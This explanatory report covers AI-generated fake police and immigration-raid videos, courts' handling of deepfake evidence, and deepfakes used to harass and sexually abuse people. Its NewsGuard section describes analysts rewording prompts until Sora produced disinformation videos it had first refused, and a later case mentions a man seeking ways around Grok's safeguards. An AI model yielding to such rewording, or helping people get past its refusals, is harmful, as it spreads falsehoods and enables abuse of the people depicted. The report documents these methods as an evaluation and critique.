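The armoured-truck clip came from Bodycam Stories, a Facebook page that was open about making things up, but it had a timestamp in the style of Axon, a leading maker of police body cameras. Miller, in *Video Does NOT Really Show Local Officer Ordering Driver*, compared the clip with genuine footage and found that real Axon timestamps have a slash through each zero, a detail that few viewers would know and that this timestamp lacked. A false timestamp makes a fictional clip look more authentic, and this one would mislead viewers considerably more if someone cropped out the AI label in the opposite corner.

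Real people acted out the traffic stop in Miami, so an AI detector or watermark reader would not have helped. The YouTube channel Bodycam Declassified mixes authentic police footage with scripted scenes, and viewers cannot tell from its general description which kind a particular video is. Three weeks after the channel posted the scene, an X user shared it in a vertical format with the words "Real policing. Real humanity." Thompson, in *FAKE Bodycam Footage Shows Traffic Stop Skit Of Nervous Teen*, exposed it by looking up "Apple Springs, Florida", the name on the patrol car, and matching the street to Miami. Fact-checkers used such checks of place and source long before video generators existed.

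### Fake clips of immigration agents

In the autumn of 2025, AI-generated videos of agents from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began to spread. Many seem to imitate news or bystander footage rather than bodycams. One on Facebook, showing agents leading Walmart workers onto a bus, reached 4 million views, according to 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook*. A patch on one uniform read "POICE", and an agent walked sideways with one leg passing through the other. Some commenters noticed the strange walk, while others discussed the workers' immigration papers as if the raid had happened.

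The person behind that account seemed to have no stake in American immigration policy and was posting what Facebook's algorithm and payments rewarded, according to extracts from the same investigation in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly profiting from the dehumanisation of immigrant communities*. Clips in which the agents lose were also popular, so either side can be profitable. Briceño (2025), in *Don't fall for video of priest turning away ICE agents*, describes generated videos of a priest defending his church, which drew thousands of shares. Lead Stories' *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (2025) traced another set to the account @mikewaynedotcom.

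*Flood of AI-generated ICE videos risks undermining trust in real footage* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the detection company TruthScan collected more than 200 such clips from a single Instagram account. Every clip lasted exactly 10 or 15 seconds, the two lengths that OpenAI's Sora 2 offered, and most had no watermark. TruthScan sells detection, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the reporters checked the account themselves and found that it was still posting and that some clips had reached millions of views.

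### NewsGuard's test of Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 in a free app on 30 September 2025. Two weeks later NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how easily Sora 2 could be used to make videos of such claims (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). Two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora's rules already barred videos of public figures. They entered each claim as a plain statement. If Sora blocked a request, they reworded it up to twice.

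Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims (80%), 11 at the first attempt and 5 after rewording. One video showed immigration officers detaining a toddler, and the analysts found it more realistic than the blurry image that originally accompanied the claim. Sora produced videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

Sora produced a video for 80% of the claims within three tries, but 55% is the better estimate for someone who asks once. With only 20 claims, both numbers are rough. Even if the claims had been a random sample, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. NewsGuard also did not test how many viewers the videos would fool. Most of the videos showed a news presenter reading out the false claim, which is much easier to animate than a struggle between two people. The test therefore shows that Sora's refusals were unreliable,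 but it is only indirect evidence about fake police footage.

Sora refused to depict four claims, including one that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. In the same month, three Sora videos that seemed to show police pepper-spraying Antifa protesters drew millions of views. Refusing one version of the scene evidently did not stop other users from generating a very similar one.

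OpenAI has since closed the Sora app and website, on 26 April 2026, and scheduled the programming interface that let other software use the model to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company said it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power, and Sora was using a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It did not give misuse as the reason. OpenAI now plans to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. Sora's absence has probably made little difference to the supply of fakes, since rival generators remain available and the old clips can still circulate.

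### How labels disappear

The YouTube description of the "Patrol 24 Hours" channel included a disclaimer that the videos were AI adaptations of real events and had nothing to do with the actual police. But the individual clips had no such notice, and investigators say that the operator removed the watermarks. A person who came across a clip on TikTok or Facebook had no reason to look for the YouTube page. The X user who shared the Miami traffic stop video also separated it from its description, perhaps without knowing that it was fiction.

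Satire is especially easy to separate from its context. *Videos Of ICE Taking Away Cats And Dogs Are NOT Real* (Malashenko, 2025) traced videos of agents arresting chihuahuas to online jokes. Early versions of the videos had a watermark naming the app. People who repost a clip can also give it a new story. In January 2026, a generated video of a woman fighting off an ICE agent spread with the claim that she was Cherokee. Lead Stories' *Fake Video Of Cherokee Woman Fighting Off ICE Agent* (2026) reported that the original account had never suggested this and that its videos seemed to portray women from Central or South America.

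Sora's visible watermark moved around the frame during playback, apparently to stop people from cropping it out, according to Lead Stories' *Fake Video Of ICE Entering Class At Cal State University* (2026). The Facebook account that posted the Walmart clip covered the watermarks with text. NewsGuard's analysts removed one with a free online tool in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur that a casual viewer might miss.

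Even when a label stays on a video, it may not alert viewers. The pepper-spray videos drew millions of views with Sora's watermark still on them, and the immigration-raid clip that ZDF broadcast by mistake had the watermark too. Some viewers do not know what the Sora logo means, and others do not notice it. The invisible watermark in the Orlando clip survived at least one upload to social media, but it did not help viewers until a fact-checker ran the clip through Google's tool, after the video had been online for months.

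### Weighing the harms

A false complaint takes up investigators' time and could put an innocent officer under suspicion if the clip names a real police station or shows a recognisable face. The clips described here mostly feature invented people, which limits the risk to innocent officers, but they still burden police forces. The Las Vegas police had to warn the public about a rise in generated images and videos of their officers, according to DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026).

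Lee Ung-Hyeok, a professor of police science at Konkuk University, told Financial News that the South Korean clips breed distrust of public authority. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured viewers' trust before and after watching them. Fake clips could also make some viewers see the police more favorably. Someone who sees the Miami skit as "real policing" may form too high an opinion of the police, and a viewer who dislikes immigrants may enjoy the fake deportations. The South Korean clips also put the reputation of Chinese people at risk. Both cases involved invented misconduct by Chinese people, who may suffer more from such clips than the officers do.

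The most serious risk is that people will dismiss genuine evidence of police violence. In January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis shot dead two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Officials said that Good had tried to run over an officer and that Pretti had drawn a gun. According to DW, bystanders' videos contradicted both statements. Fake videos of ICE agents were filling the same social media feeds at the time. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American research group, warned that such fakes could undermine legal processes and trust in eyewitnesses.

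In this case the real footage was still effective as evidence, largely because several people had filmed each shooting from different angles. A single recording would be easier to dismiss. Reviewers in the crisis-video study by Liang and colleagues labelled genuine footage as generated in more than a fifth of their judgments, so people often sincerely doubt real footage even when nobody encourages them to. Lawyers have also begun to challenge real bodycam recordings in court.

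Bodycam footage should be easier to verify than an anonymous CCTV clip, because a police force can check its own cameras and dispatch records. But the public has to trust the force's answer, which is hard when the video seems to show its officers abusing someone. American officials have not always helped to build that trust. In January the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer arrested after a protest against ICE, that made her appear to be sobbing. When asked about it, a White House spokesman replied that "the memes will continue", according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien.

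## Fabricated video and the deepfake defence in court

When a recording is disputed, a court can accept a fake or reject genuine footage because someone has suggested it might be fake. Guarding against one mistake tends to make the other more likely, because a judge who demands more proof of authenticity will also reject genuine recordings that lack it.

### What authentication requires

Anyone who offers a video as evidence must authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim. In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the video is genuine. Iowa uses the same test, which Hruska (2026) describes as not a high burden.

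In a jury trial, the judge usually decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the video is real. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that it is real may still have to let the jury see it. The jury then decides how much weight the video deserves. Much of the argument in the cases below is about whether a weakness in the evidence should keep a video out or just make the jury more cautious.

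A witness to the events can authenticate a video by confirming that it shows what happened. Someone who installed or operated the camera can also authenticate it. If neither is available, the court may rely on the contents of the recording and the surrounding circumstances, such as a recognisable room, a tattoo, or a time that fits other records. Courts also look at the chain of custody, which is the account of who held the file between the recording and the trial.

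### A fabricated witness in California

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked for judgment without a trial and filed videos that seemed to show a witness speaking. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that two were fake. She wrote that the person in them spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and did not pause where a speaker normally would. The mouth movements also did not match the words.

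The judge suspected that AI had altered or created nine exhibits, according to extracts from her order published by EDRM. She could compare the suspect clips with another exhibit that appeared to be a real recording of the same woman. In the suspect clips, the face hardly moved and the picture looped.

The file's metadata, the technical details stored with it, also counted against the plaintiffs. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running a version of Apple's software from years before the company introduced its AI features. If the metadata was accurate, the phone's own AI could not explain the strange picture, and if it was inaccurate, someone had probably tampered with the file.

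In July 2025 Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and explain why she should not dismiss the case. She dismissed it on 9 September. She wrote that the penalty would show the court's "zero tolerance" for passing off deepfakes as evidence, according to Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025). TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that in early November she refused to reconsider.

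The judge noticed these fakes because they were crude, so the case is weak evidence that courts would catch a convincing one. It also provides little evidence about synthetic body movement, because the faults she described were mostly in the face and voice.

Fabricated security or bodycam footage would be a more direct test, but the main reported disputes have not involved any. According to written testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a November 2025 memorandum for the federal committee on evidence rules found no reported case about a deepfake offered as evidence. *Mendones* had been decided two months earlier, but it was a trial-court order, and such orders often go unreported.

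In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary said it was investigating one of its officers over the alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) reports that the force had taken the officer off frontline duties but made no arrest. *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) refers to manipulated digital content. Neither report says that the material was video, and it could equally have been written statements. Prosecutors were still working out which cases the allegations might affect.

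### Defendants who say that the footage is fake

In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario man stood trial on charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one. He had approached an officer who was conducting a traffic stop, and the officer's bodycam and the police car's camera recorded the whole encounter. The accused suggested that the footage was altered or a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him, according to CANTECH Law's *Criminal court provides significant discussion of screening electronic evidence for AI fakery* (2026). Justice Brock Jones rejected the claims because no evidence supported them.

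The Canada Evidence Act sets a threshold much like the American one. The party offering an electronic record needs evidence capable of supporting a finding that the record is what it purports to be. Footage from two cameras makes this threshold easier to meet, since a forger would have to alter both recordings and keep every movement consistent between the two angles. The second camera is less reassuring if the alleged forger is the police force that owns both. Even then, the accused could be expected to point to something specific, such as a mismatch between the recordings or a gap in the file records.

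The Iowa Supreme Court considered a harder case in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept, but police never found the device that recorded it and could not establish the file's history. The defendant, Max Amyda, argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made.

The court ruled against him unanimously on 9 October 2026, according to the appellate blog On Brief. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that Iowa's authentication rule accepts circumstantial evidence. The woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her own body and a distinctive tattoo on Amyda's hand, so a jury could reasonably conclude that the video showed what the prosecution said it did.

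Amyda also relied on the best-evidence rule, which limits the use of copies. Iowa allows a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Amyda's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court accepted that convincing fakes are a growing risk, but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about a particular recording.

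The ruling seems right on these facts, but recognising a room and a tattoo is weaker proof than it used to be. The woman was asleep, so she could confirm the setting and the people but not the event. Someone with photographs of the room and the people could now generate a scene with the same details. The fake Evin prison clip passed the BBC's location check in the same way.

The court did not have to decide how much evidence would have been enough. The looping picture and inconsistent metadata in *Mendones* give some idea. A challenger might also find the photograph from which a fake was made, as investigators did with the Evin clip, or produce a longer original that shows something else. Proof that the person shown was elsewhere at the time would also be strong, because it does not depend on anyone spotting a flaw in the picture.

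### New York's stricter test

Eight months earlier, New York's highest court had reached the opposite result, four to three, in *Matter of M.S.* The case concerned three videos that appeared to show a man sexually abusing his partner's 14-year-old daughter in the family's living room in 2019. A family court had relied on them to find that the mother had failed to protect her children.

The FBI found the videos on the computer of a stranger under investigation over child abuse images. He told an agent that he had hacked into a home security camera and saved parts of what he saw. The stranger did not testify, nor did the boyfriend, the mother or either child. The daughter tearfully denied abuse when interviewers asked her about it, but the family court found her denial unconvincing.

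Writing for the majority in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, Wilson (2026) applied *Patterson*, a 1999 precedent about a shop's security tape of a robbery. A police officer had confirmed that the tape showed the shop's layout, and the court held that this was not enough. Wilson found the foundation in *M.S.* even weaker because the clips were excerpts from a longer recording that nobody had recovered, a man facing prosecution had selected them, and about two and a half years had passed before the FBI found them.

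Police had confirmed that the living room matched the videos. Wilson answered that most fakes use details of real places and people, so matching those details has become a more suspect way to authenticate a video. The issue was whether the events were real. The FBI agent had said he noticed no signs of tampering, but no one had asked him whether he had looked for them or was trained to detect them.

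The dissenters thought the fabrication theory absurd. Judge Shirley Troutman pointed out that no one had said "deepfake" in family court, where the objection had been that the videos might have been altered. Judge Madeline Singas listed details a forger would have had to get right. Objects visible in the videos later turned up in the boyfriend's locked bedroom, where there was no camera. In one clip the two people discussed a "shot", and the clip was dated shortly after the girl's real vaccinations. Singas also cited research showing that no software available by 2022 could have generated such videos convincingly.

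The dissenters have a much stronger argument on whether the videos were real. Wilson replied that the likelihood of alteration was "beside the point", because the agency offering the videos had to establish their reliability and had not. He stressed that the court was not calling them false, and that some witness might have authenticated them. The agent might have been able to authenticate them if a lawyer had asked him a few more questions.

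Troutman doubted that this would help in future cases. The boyfriend would be unlikely to testify that videos of his own crimes were accurate, and the majority agreed that the child should not have to testify. That leaves experts, and she asked whether there are enough of them for every case in which an alleged abuser claims a video is fake. Detection software might fill some of the gap, but only if its error rate on that kind of footage is known.

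In *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, retired judge Dollinger (2026) writes that the state's courts appear to have a new rule. Weber (2026), in *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, also thinks the court has probably raised the standard for authenticating video. The *Amyda* video might well have failed authentication in New York, since it too came without an original device or a known history. The main difference is the woman's testimony, which may or may not have satisfied Wilson.

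Singas's argument about the state of the technology works for a file that the FBI held in 2022, because nobody could have made that file with a later generator, but it does not work for a clip that first surfaces in 2026. The date on which someone reliable took custody of a recording is therefore becoming more important as evidence.

### Missing minutes in a home security recording

A video can mislead even if every frame is real. *United States v. Belt* concerned a killing on an Indian reservation in South Dakota. A Ring home security camera owned by the victim's aunt recorded much of the violence, along with the defendants' vehicle and shouts of "Run him over". But the footage had gaps, one of them longer than 22 minutes, and a car ran over the victim during one of the gaps. The jury convicted both defendants of second-degree murder, and they received sentences of 22 and 27 years.

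On appeal they argued that the victim's sister had been driving and that the aunt had deleted footage to protect her. Favro, in *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes*, reports that the federal appeals court was divided. The majority said the government had cleared a "low bar" because the video was consistent with eyewitness accounts. It thought deliberate deletion unlikely because the gaps in the footage seemed random, and said gaps affect how much weight a recording deserves rather than whether a jury may see it.

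Judge Jane Kelly would have ordered a new trial. The FBI agent had downloaded the footage from the aunt's phone without finding out whether the camera recorded continuously or only when something moved. This omission is serious because motion activation could innocently explain gaps in the footage, while gaps in a continuous recording would be suspicious.

On 14 July 2026, the full Eighth Circuit declined to rehear *United States v. Belt*. Judge Ralph Erickson dissented from that order, writing that advances in generated video should make courts "more stringent in considering foundation". His conclusion is reasonable, but deepfakes are an odd reason for it here. The defendants alleged that someone had deleted footage, which people could do long before video generators existed, so it was already sensible to ask how the camera worked.

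### The liar's dividend

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a dishonest person gains when convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In court it takes the form of the deepfake defence. A defendant may also raise that defence honestly, and a court cannot tell from the claim alone whether it is honest.

The best-known experiments concern politicians. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician's supposed response. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support when the report was in writing, but was largely ineffective when people had seen a video.

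This is mildly encouraging for courts, but it may not last. The experiments took place before video generators were as good as they are now, and people now have better reasons to doubt what they see. A small amount of doubt could also matter more to a juror than to a voter deciding whether to keep supporting someone, because a juror has to acquit if a reasonable doubt remains.

The deepfake defence failed in *Medow* and *Amyda*. In *Matter of M.S.* the mother succeeded without proving that the videos were fabricated. It would be unfair to call her a liar for this, since she had refused to watch them and the court did not decide whether they were real.

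### The openly synthetic video of Christopher Pelkey

Authentication is not an issue when everyone agrees that a video is synthetic. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage incident at a red light in Arizona. At Horcasitas's sentencing for manslaughter in May 2025, Pelkey's family played an AI-generated video in which Pelkey's likeness addressed the court. The likeness first said that it was a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025).

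His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, which expressed forgiveness. The family's lawyer told The Copper Courier that Arizona lets victims give impact statements in any digital format. Victims give these statements after the verdict, once the fact-finding part of the trial is over.

Judge Todd Lang said that he loved the video and felt it was "genuine", and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character others had described that day. He imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had sought, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. It is not obvious that a message of forgiveness lengthened the sentence. The family had asked for the maximum, and CBS News reports that Lang also remarked on what the video showed about the family. Nearly 50 letters from relatives and friends expressed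 a message similar to the video's.

Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The appeals court threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on the AI depiction, as Brown notes. Horcasitas will have a new sentencing hearing, according to gen-ai.news' *Court Orders Man to Be Resentenced After Judge Was Affected by AI* (2026), but his conviction stands.

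The video opened with an honest disclosure, but an experienced judge still spoke of Pelkey's forgiveness as if Pelkey had expressed it himself. Viewers can know from a label that software made the picture and still forget who wrote the words. If Wales had read the same words aloud and said she thought her brother would have forgiven his killer, listeners would have understood them as her opinion.

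### Two proposed American rules

American rulemakers have drafted separate rules for openly machine-made evidence and for suspected deepfakes. Neither is in force.

Proposed Rule 707 covers output that a party acknowledges came from a machine, when that output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A court could admit such output without an expert only if it met Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, which concern reliable methods and sufficient data. Law360 reports that the draft exempts basic scientific instruments. The rule might cover a gait-matching program like the one in the Capitol pipe-bomb case. The party would then have to do more than give the jury a score of 94%. It could, for instance, produce validation studies that show a low error rate, an approach that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) suggests.

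The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published proposed Rule 707 for comment in 2025 but did not advance it in May 2026. Instead, it revised the draft and chose to study it further along with deepfakes, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect, even if the committee revives it.

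Draft Rule 901(c), which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has prepared but not approved, would deal with deepfakes in two steps. First, whoever challenges an item would have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is a deepfake. If they did, the party offering the item would have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. At that stage, a judge who put the chance of authenticity at 40% would have to exclude the video. Favro notes that both steps would take place without the jury present, so jurors would not hear baseless accusations that the judge had dismissed.

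The table applies the first step to the five disputes, as if the draft rule had governed each of them.

| Case | What the challenger could point to | Enough to shift the burden? |
|---|---|---|
| *Mendones* | Looping picture, robotic speech, metadata that did not fit | Probably |
| *Medow* | An alleged police conspiracy, without evidence | No |
| *Amyda* | Publicity about deepfakes in general | No |
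| *Matter of M.S.* | A hacker as the source, excerpts only, a long gap in custody | Probably not |
| *Belt* | Missing footage and a relative with a possible motive to delete it | Probably not |

Favro suggests that the rule could address the issues in *Belt*, but that depends on its wording. Committee members preferred to limit it to items fabricated with generative AI, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, and such a rule would not cover deleting part of a real recording. The draft would also keep the ordinary test, so a court that found the initial foundation too weak, as New York's did, could still exclude a video before anyone had to prove fabrication.

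The rule is harder to apply to a very good fake of an innocent person, who might find no flaw in the footage and have only sworn testimony that the event never happened. If this testimony is enough to shift the burden, any defendant willing to lie under oath can shift it too. If it isn't, the rule offers little protection against the best fakes. Requiring testimony would at least make it riskier to call a video fake, because a defendant who testifies faces cross-examination and a possible perjury charge.

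The argument for leaving the rules alone is that they have worked so far. Kolakowski stopped the fake in *Mendones*, and the Iowa court dealt with a speculative claim, both without a special rule. Law360 reports that the federal committee decided in November 2024 that existing rules were sufficient for deepfakes, but kept the draft ready in case that changed. A rule written around today's generators could also become outdated.

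Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who proposed an early version of Rule 901(c) with the law professor Maura Grossman, argues that the scale of the problem is new. There has always been fake evidence, he said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, "but never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) adds that even experts will struggle to identify fakes and that many doubt a definitive technical solution will arrive soon. The small number of known cases is a poor argument against these concerns because it includes only detected fakes.

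The disagreement among judges seems a better reason for new guidance. In New York and the Eighth Circuit, judges reviewing the same recordings disagreed about whether doubts about a file's history should keep it out or only reduce its weight. A rule that settled this would help both sides prepare, even if deepfakes stayed rare. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, a submission from LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers.

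As of June 2026, Canada had no single set of rules on AI in criminal proceedings and still relied on existing law, including the Canada Evidence Act, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026). The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* lists notices about AI from several Canadian courts, but these mostly concern its use in the documents that lawyers and litigants submit. A Canadian judge faced with a disputed bodycam recording therefore has *Medow* as an example, but no counterpart to the two-step test in draft Rule 901(c).

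## Animating real people to humiliate, threaten or sexually abuse them

Like the video of Christopher Pelkey at his killer's sentencing, an abusive clip can affect people who know it is synthetic, including the person it shows. The documented cases involve humiliation, threats and sexual abuse, sometimes combined, but most of the new laws cover only sexual abuse.

### Fake arrests and fake teachers

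A viral clip made to look like police bodycam footage showed officers handcuffing Pokelawls, a Canadian streamer with more than a million Twitch followers, but no arrest had taken place. The clip imitated his looks and voice, and many viewers believed it at first, according to Spilled's *Viral video showing Pokelawls getting arrested by police is completely AI-generated*. The dialogue was comic ("For a fart?"), so the maker may have meant it as a joke. Spilled reports no response from Pokelawls and no damage to his career. He could also have answered the clip in front of a large audience, which most people cannot do.

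Teachers are more exposed because the videos' audience is at their own school. In 2023, high-school students near New York City posted deepfake videos of a middle-school principal appearing to deliver a racist rant and threaten to bring a machine gun to school. Parents accused the district of playing down the threat, according to Best Life's *Students Created Deepfake Video of Principal Making Profane Rant*. In Maine, a superintendent had to defend a teacher after a fake video of the teacher spread online, according to WABI's *AOS 47 teacher target of deepfake video, Orrington superintendent says* (2025).

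A Florida middle school wrote to parents about several TikTok videos with AI-generated versions of its teachers and administrators. FOX 35 Orlando's *Is your child using AI responsibly?* reports that the videos encouraged students to "slander" staff, and that one threatened them. The school acknowledged in its letter that some people might see such videos as jokes or a trend.

### Threats against named people

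Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian group that was campaigning against video games that glorify rape and sexual torture. In 2025 harassers sent her hundreds of abusive posts, and many of the AI-generated pictures showed her dead. In some of the videos she wore a blue floral dress that she owned and had worn in a newspaper photograph, according to The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times. X removed some of the material but repeatedly told her that other posts showing her violent death were within its rules. When she published examples, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore.

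Most of the material about Roper seems to have been still images. The same article describes a YouTube channel with more than 40 realistic videos, each showing a woman being shot. Experts thought the videos were probably AI-generated. YouTube closed the channel after the newspaper asked about it. The article does not say whether the women were real, so the videos may not have threatened anyone in particular.

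The best-documented threat by video targeted Jennifer Johnson, a judge in rural Florida, in September 2023. The three-minute TikTok clip imitated the game *Grand Theft Auto* rather than real footage, and showed a masked man following and killing a woman. A voice addressed Johnson by name and talked about her divorce, her children, and where she lived and worked (Norwood, 2025, *‘Not a way to live’*). Johnson told other judges that law enforcement took five months to treat the threat seriously. The maker went to trial in November 2024 and received the maximum sentence of 15 years.

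Norwood presents the case as an example of AI-fuelled threats, but the Times article says the maker most likely used a character tool in the game. The difference hardly matters to Johnson. Nobody could have mistaken the clip for a recording, and it was frightening largely because its maker knew so much about her life. The Times also says the avatar walked like her, but that was probably just an impression, because game characters normally use stock movements.

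Some threatening fakes work only if people believe them. In spring 2025 a deepfake of a student carrying a gun sent a high school into lockdown, and videos of supposed home invasions led residents to call the police. A fake like the first can frighten a whole school and put the student it shows under suspicion.

### Sexual abuse by colleagues, classmates and strangers

Between November 2025 and May 2026, a 30-year-old doctoral student in Seoul used AI to make 1,141 pornographic pictures and videos with the faces of seven women, including colleagues from his university laboratory. In September a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and 40 hours of treatment, and barred him for five years from working with children, teenagers or disabled people, according to Park (2026), in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*. Investigators found that he had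 searched for ways around the safeguards of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Both sides appealed against the sentence. At a hearing on 17 November, prosecutors again asked for three years, and the appeal court is due to rule on 15 December 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] 동료 얼굴로 딥페이크 1000개 이상 만든 中 유학생⋯징역 3년 구형*. The defence stressed that he had not shared the files. It also argued that his computer had saved them automatically as temporary files, as 郝 (2026) reports in *用AI伪造色情影像1141份，在韩留学中国博士生获刑1年半*. He had deposited 7 million won (about $5,200) with the court for each victim, but they refused the money and asked for a severe sentence.

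A defendant made and sold deepfake videos of Karina and Winter, two members of the South Korean pop group aespa. The Daegu High Court sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison and ordered 80 hours of treatment and a seven-year ban on working with minors, according to MLim (2026), in *Court Rules Prison Sentence For Creator Of Deepfake Content Targeting aespa*. These details come from SM Entertainment, the group's management company, which did not say how many videos there were.

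South Korean law now sets a minimum sentence of three years for distributing such material online for profit, according to a lawyer whom 郝 interviewed. SM Entertainment did not explain in its statement why the sentence in the aespa case was shorter. The offences may have taken place before the minimum applied, or the court may have found mitigating circumstances.

A computer technician who serviced machines at 19 schools in Busan was sentenced to three years in prison after copying about 220,000 photographs and videos from staff computers and making 20 sexual deepfakes, according to 서울신문's *PC 점검한다더니”…女교직원 194명 사진 빼돌려 딥페이크 영상 만든 30대男* (2026). The court also convicted him of illegal filming and possessing sexual exploitation material, so it is unclear how much of the sentence was for the deepfakes. The same is true of the six months a Seoul court gave the American YouTuber Johnny Somali for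 several offences, including disrupting businesses and distributing fabricated sexual content (Fortune, 2026).

Teenagers have done this to their classmates. One night in early December 2025, first-year girls at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania received messages saying that a boy in their class had made pornographic videos of them. He had allegedly used an app from Apple's App Store on photographs of five girls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one of the girls felt everyone staring at her the next morning. The boy stayed home that day, while his friends defended him and denied seeing anything, according to messages obtained by 404 Media.

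In other cases, the makers seem not to know their victims. In October 2026 TikTok users altered genuine arrest footage, apparently from reality television, to show police officers kissing and groping the people they were detaining. Most of the victims were women. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, reports that the users put these clips in front of the real arrest videos, probably to keep people watching. The fakes also make real officers appear to commit sexual assault. TikTok removed the examples the reporter had flagged.

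### What movement adds to a still image

A still picture of an officer touching a detainee leaves her reaction unclear, but movement can make her appear to respond. In some of the TikTok clips, the detainee was shown smiling, as if she welcomed the touching. Joining a fake clip to genuine footage of the same arrest may also make it seem more credible.

A longer video also leaves time for a story. Johnson's attacker could show a stalking and a killing while a voice described her private life in detail. A captioned picture could have named her, but she would not have had to watch the attack unfold.

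Researchers seem to have measured only one of these effects, credibility, and only indirectly. Sarfraz and colleagues tested whether viewers could recognise generated clips, and Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians could dismiss video of a scandal. Neither study compared moving fakes with still ones or measured how a fake affected the person in it.

The claim that video hurts victims more than pictures do is plausible, but for now it rests on argument and individual accounts. Roper, however, said that "weird little details" such as the dress made the abuse feel more real, and a still picture can contain those too.

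Whether other people believe the images are real may not be the main issue for victims of sexual deepfakes. One woman told 郝, who quotes her under a pseudonym, that the humiliation and malice are real even when other people know the images are fake. She attended the Seoul hearing and helped develop a support chatbot for victims of image-based abuse.

### Why the statistics rarely isolate video

Most of the available totals mix pictures and videos, including the court's figure of 1,141 files in the Seoul case. A 2024 study by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, also counted both, and Norwood cites its finding of tens of thousands of sexual AI-generated images and videos of 26 members of the US Congress.

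South Korean police recorded 1,553 deepfake-related cases between November 2024 and October 2025, according to *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025). This figure does not count video separately, and the police category includes blackmail and deception with AI. In one case that Moon describes, four teenagers extorted real sexual recordings from victims by lying that fake videos of them were already circulating. The statistics could include a case like that even if nobody had generated a video.

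Even an accurate count of videos would be hard to interpret. One 15-year-old boy made and distributed 590 sexual videos of female celebrities through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. A few people like him could double a national total while the number of offenders hardly changed. Counts of victims would be more informative, but many people may never learn that someone has made a deepfake of them.

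### Avatars and virtual reality

Evidence about harassment with 3D avatars is very limited. The clearest example is Johnson's case, which involved a recorded clip made with a game's graphics, probably without any data on how she moved. Research on virtual reality headsets shows that recorded movements can identify a user, but not that anyone has used such recordings to build a double of a victim.

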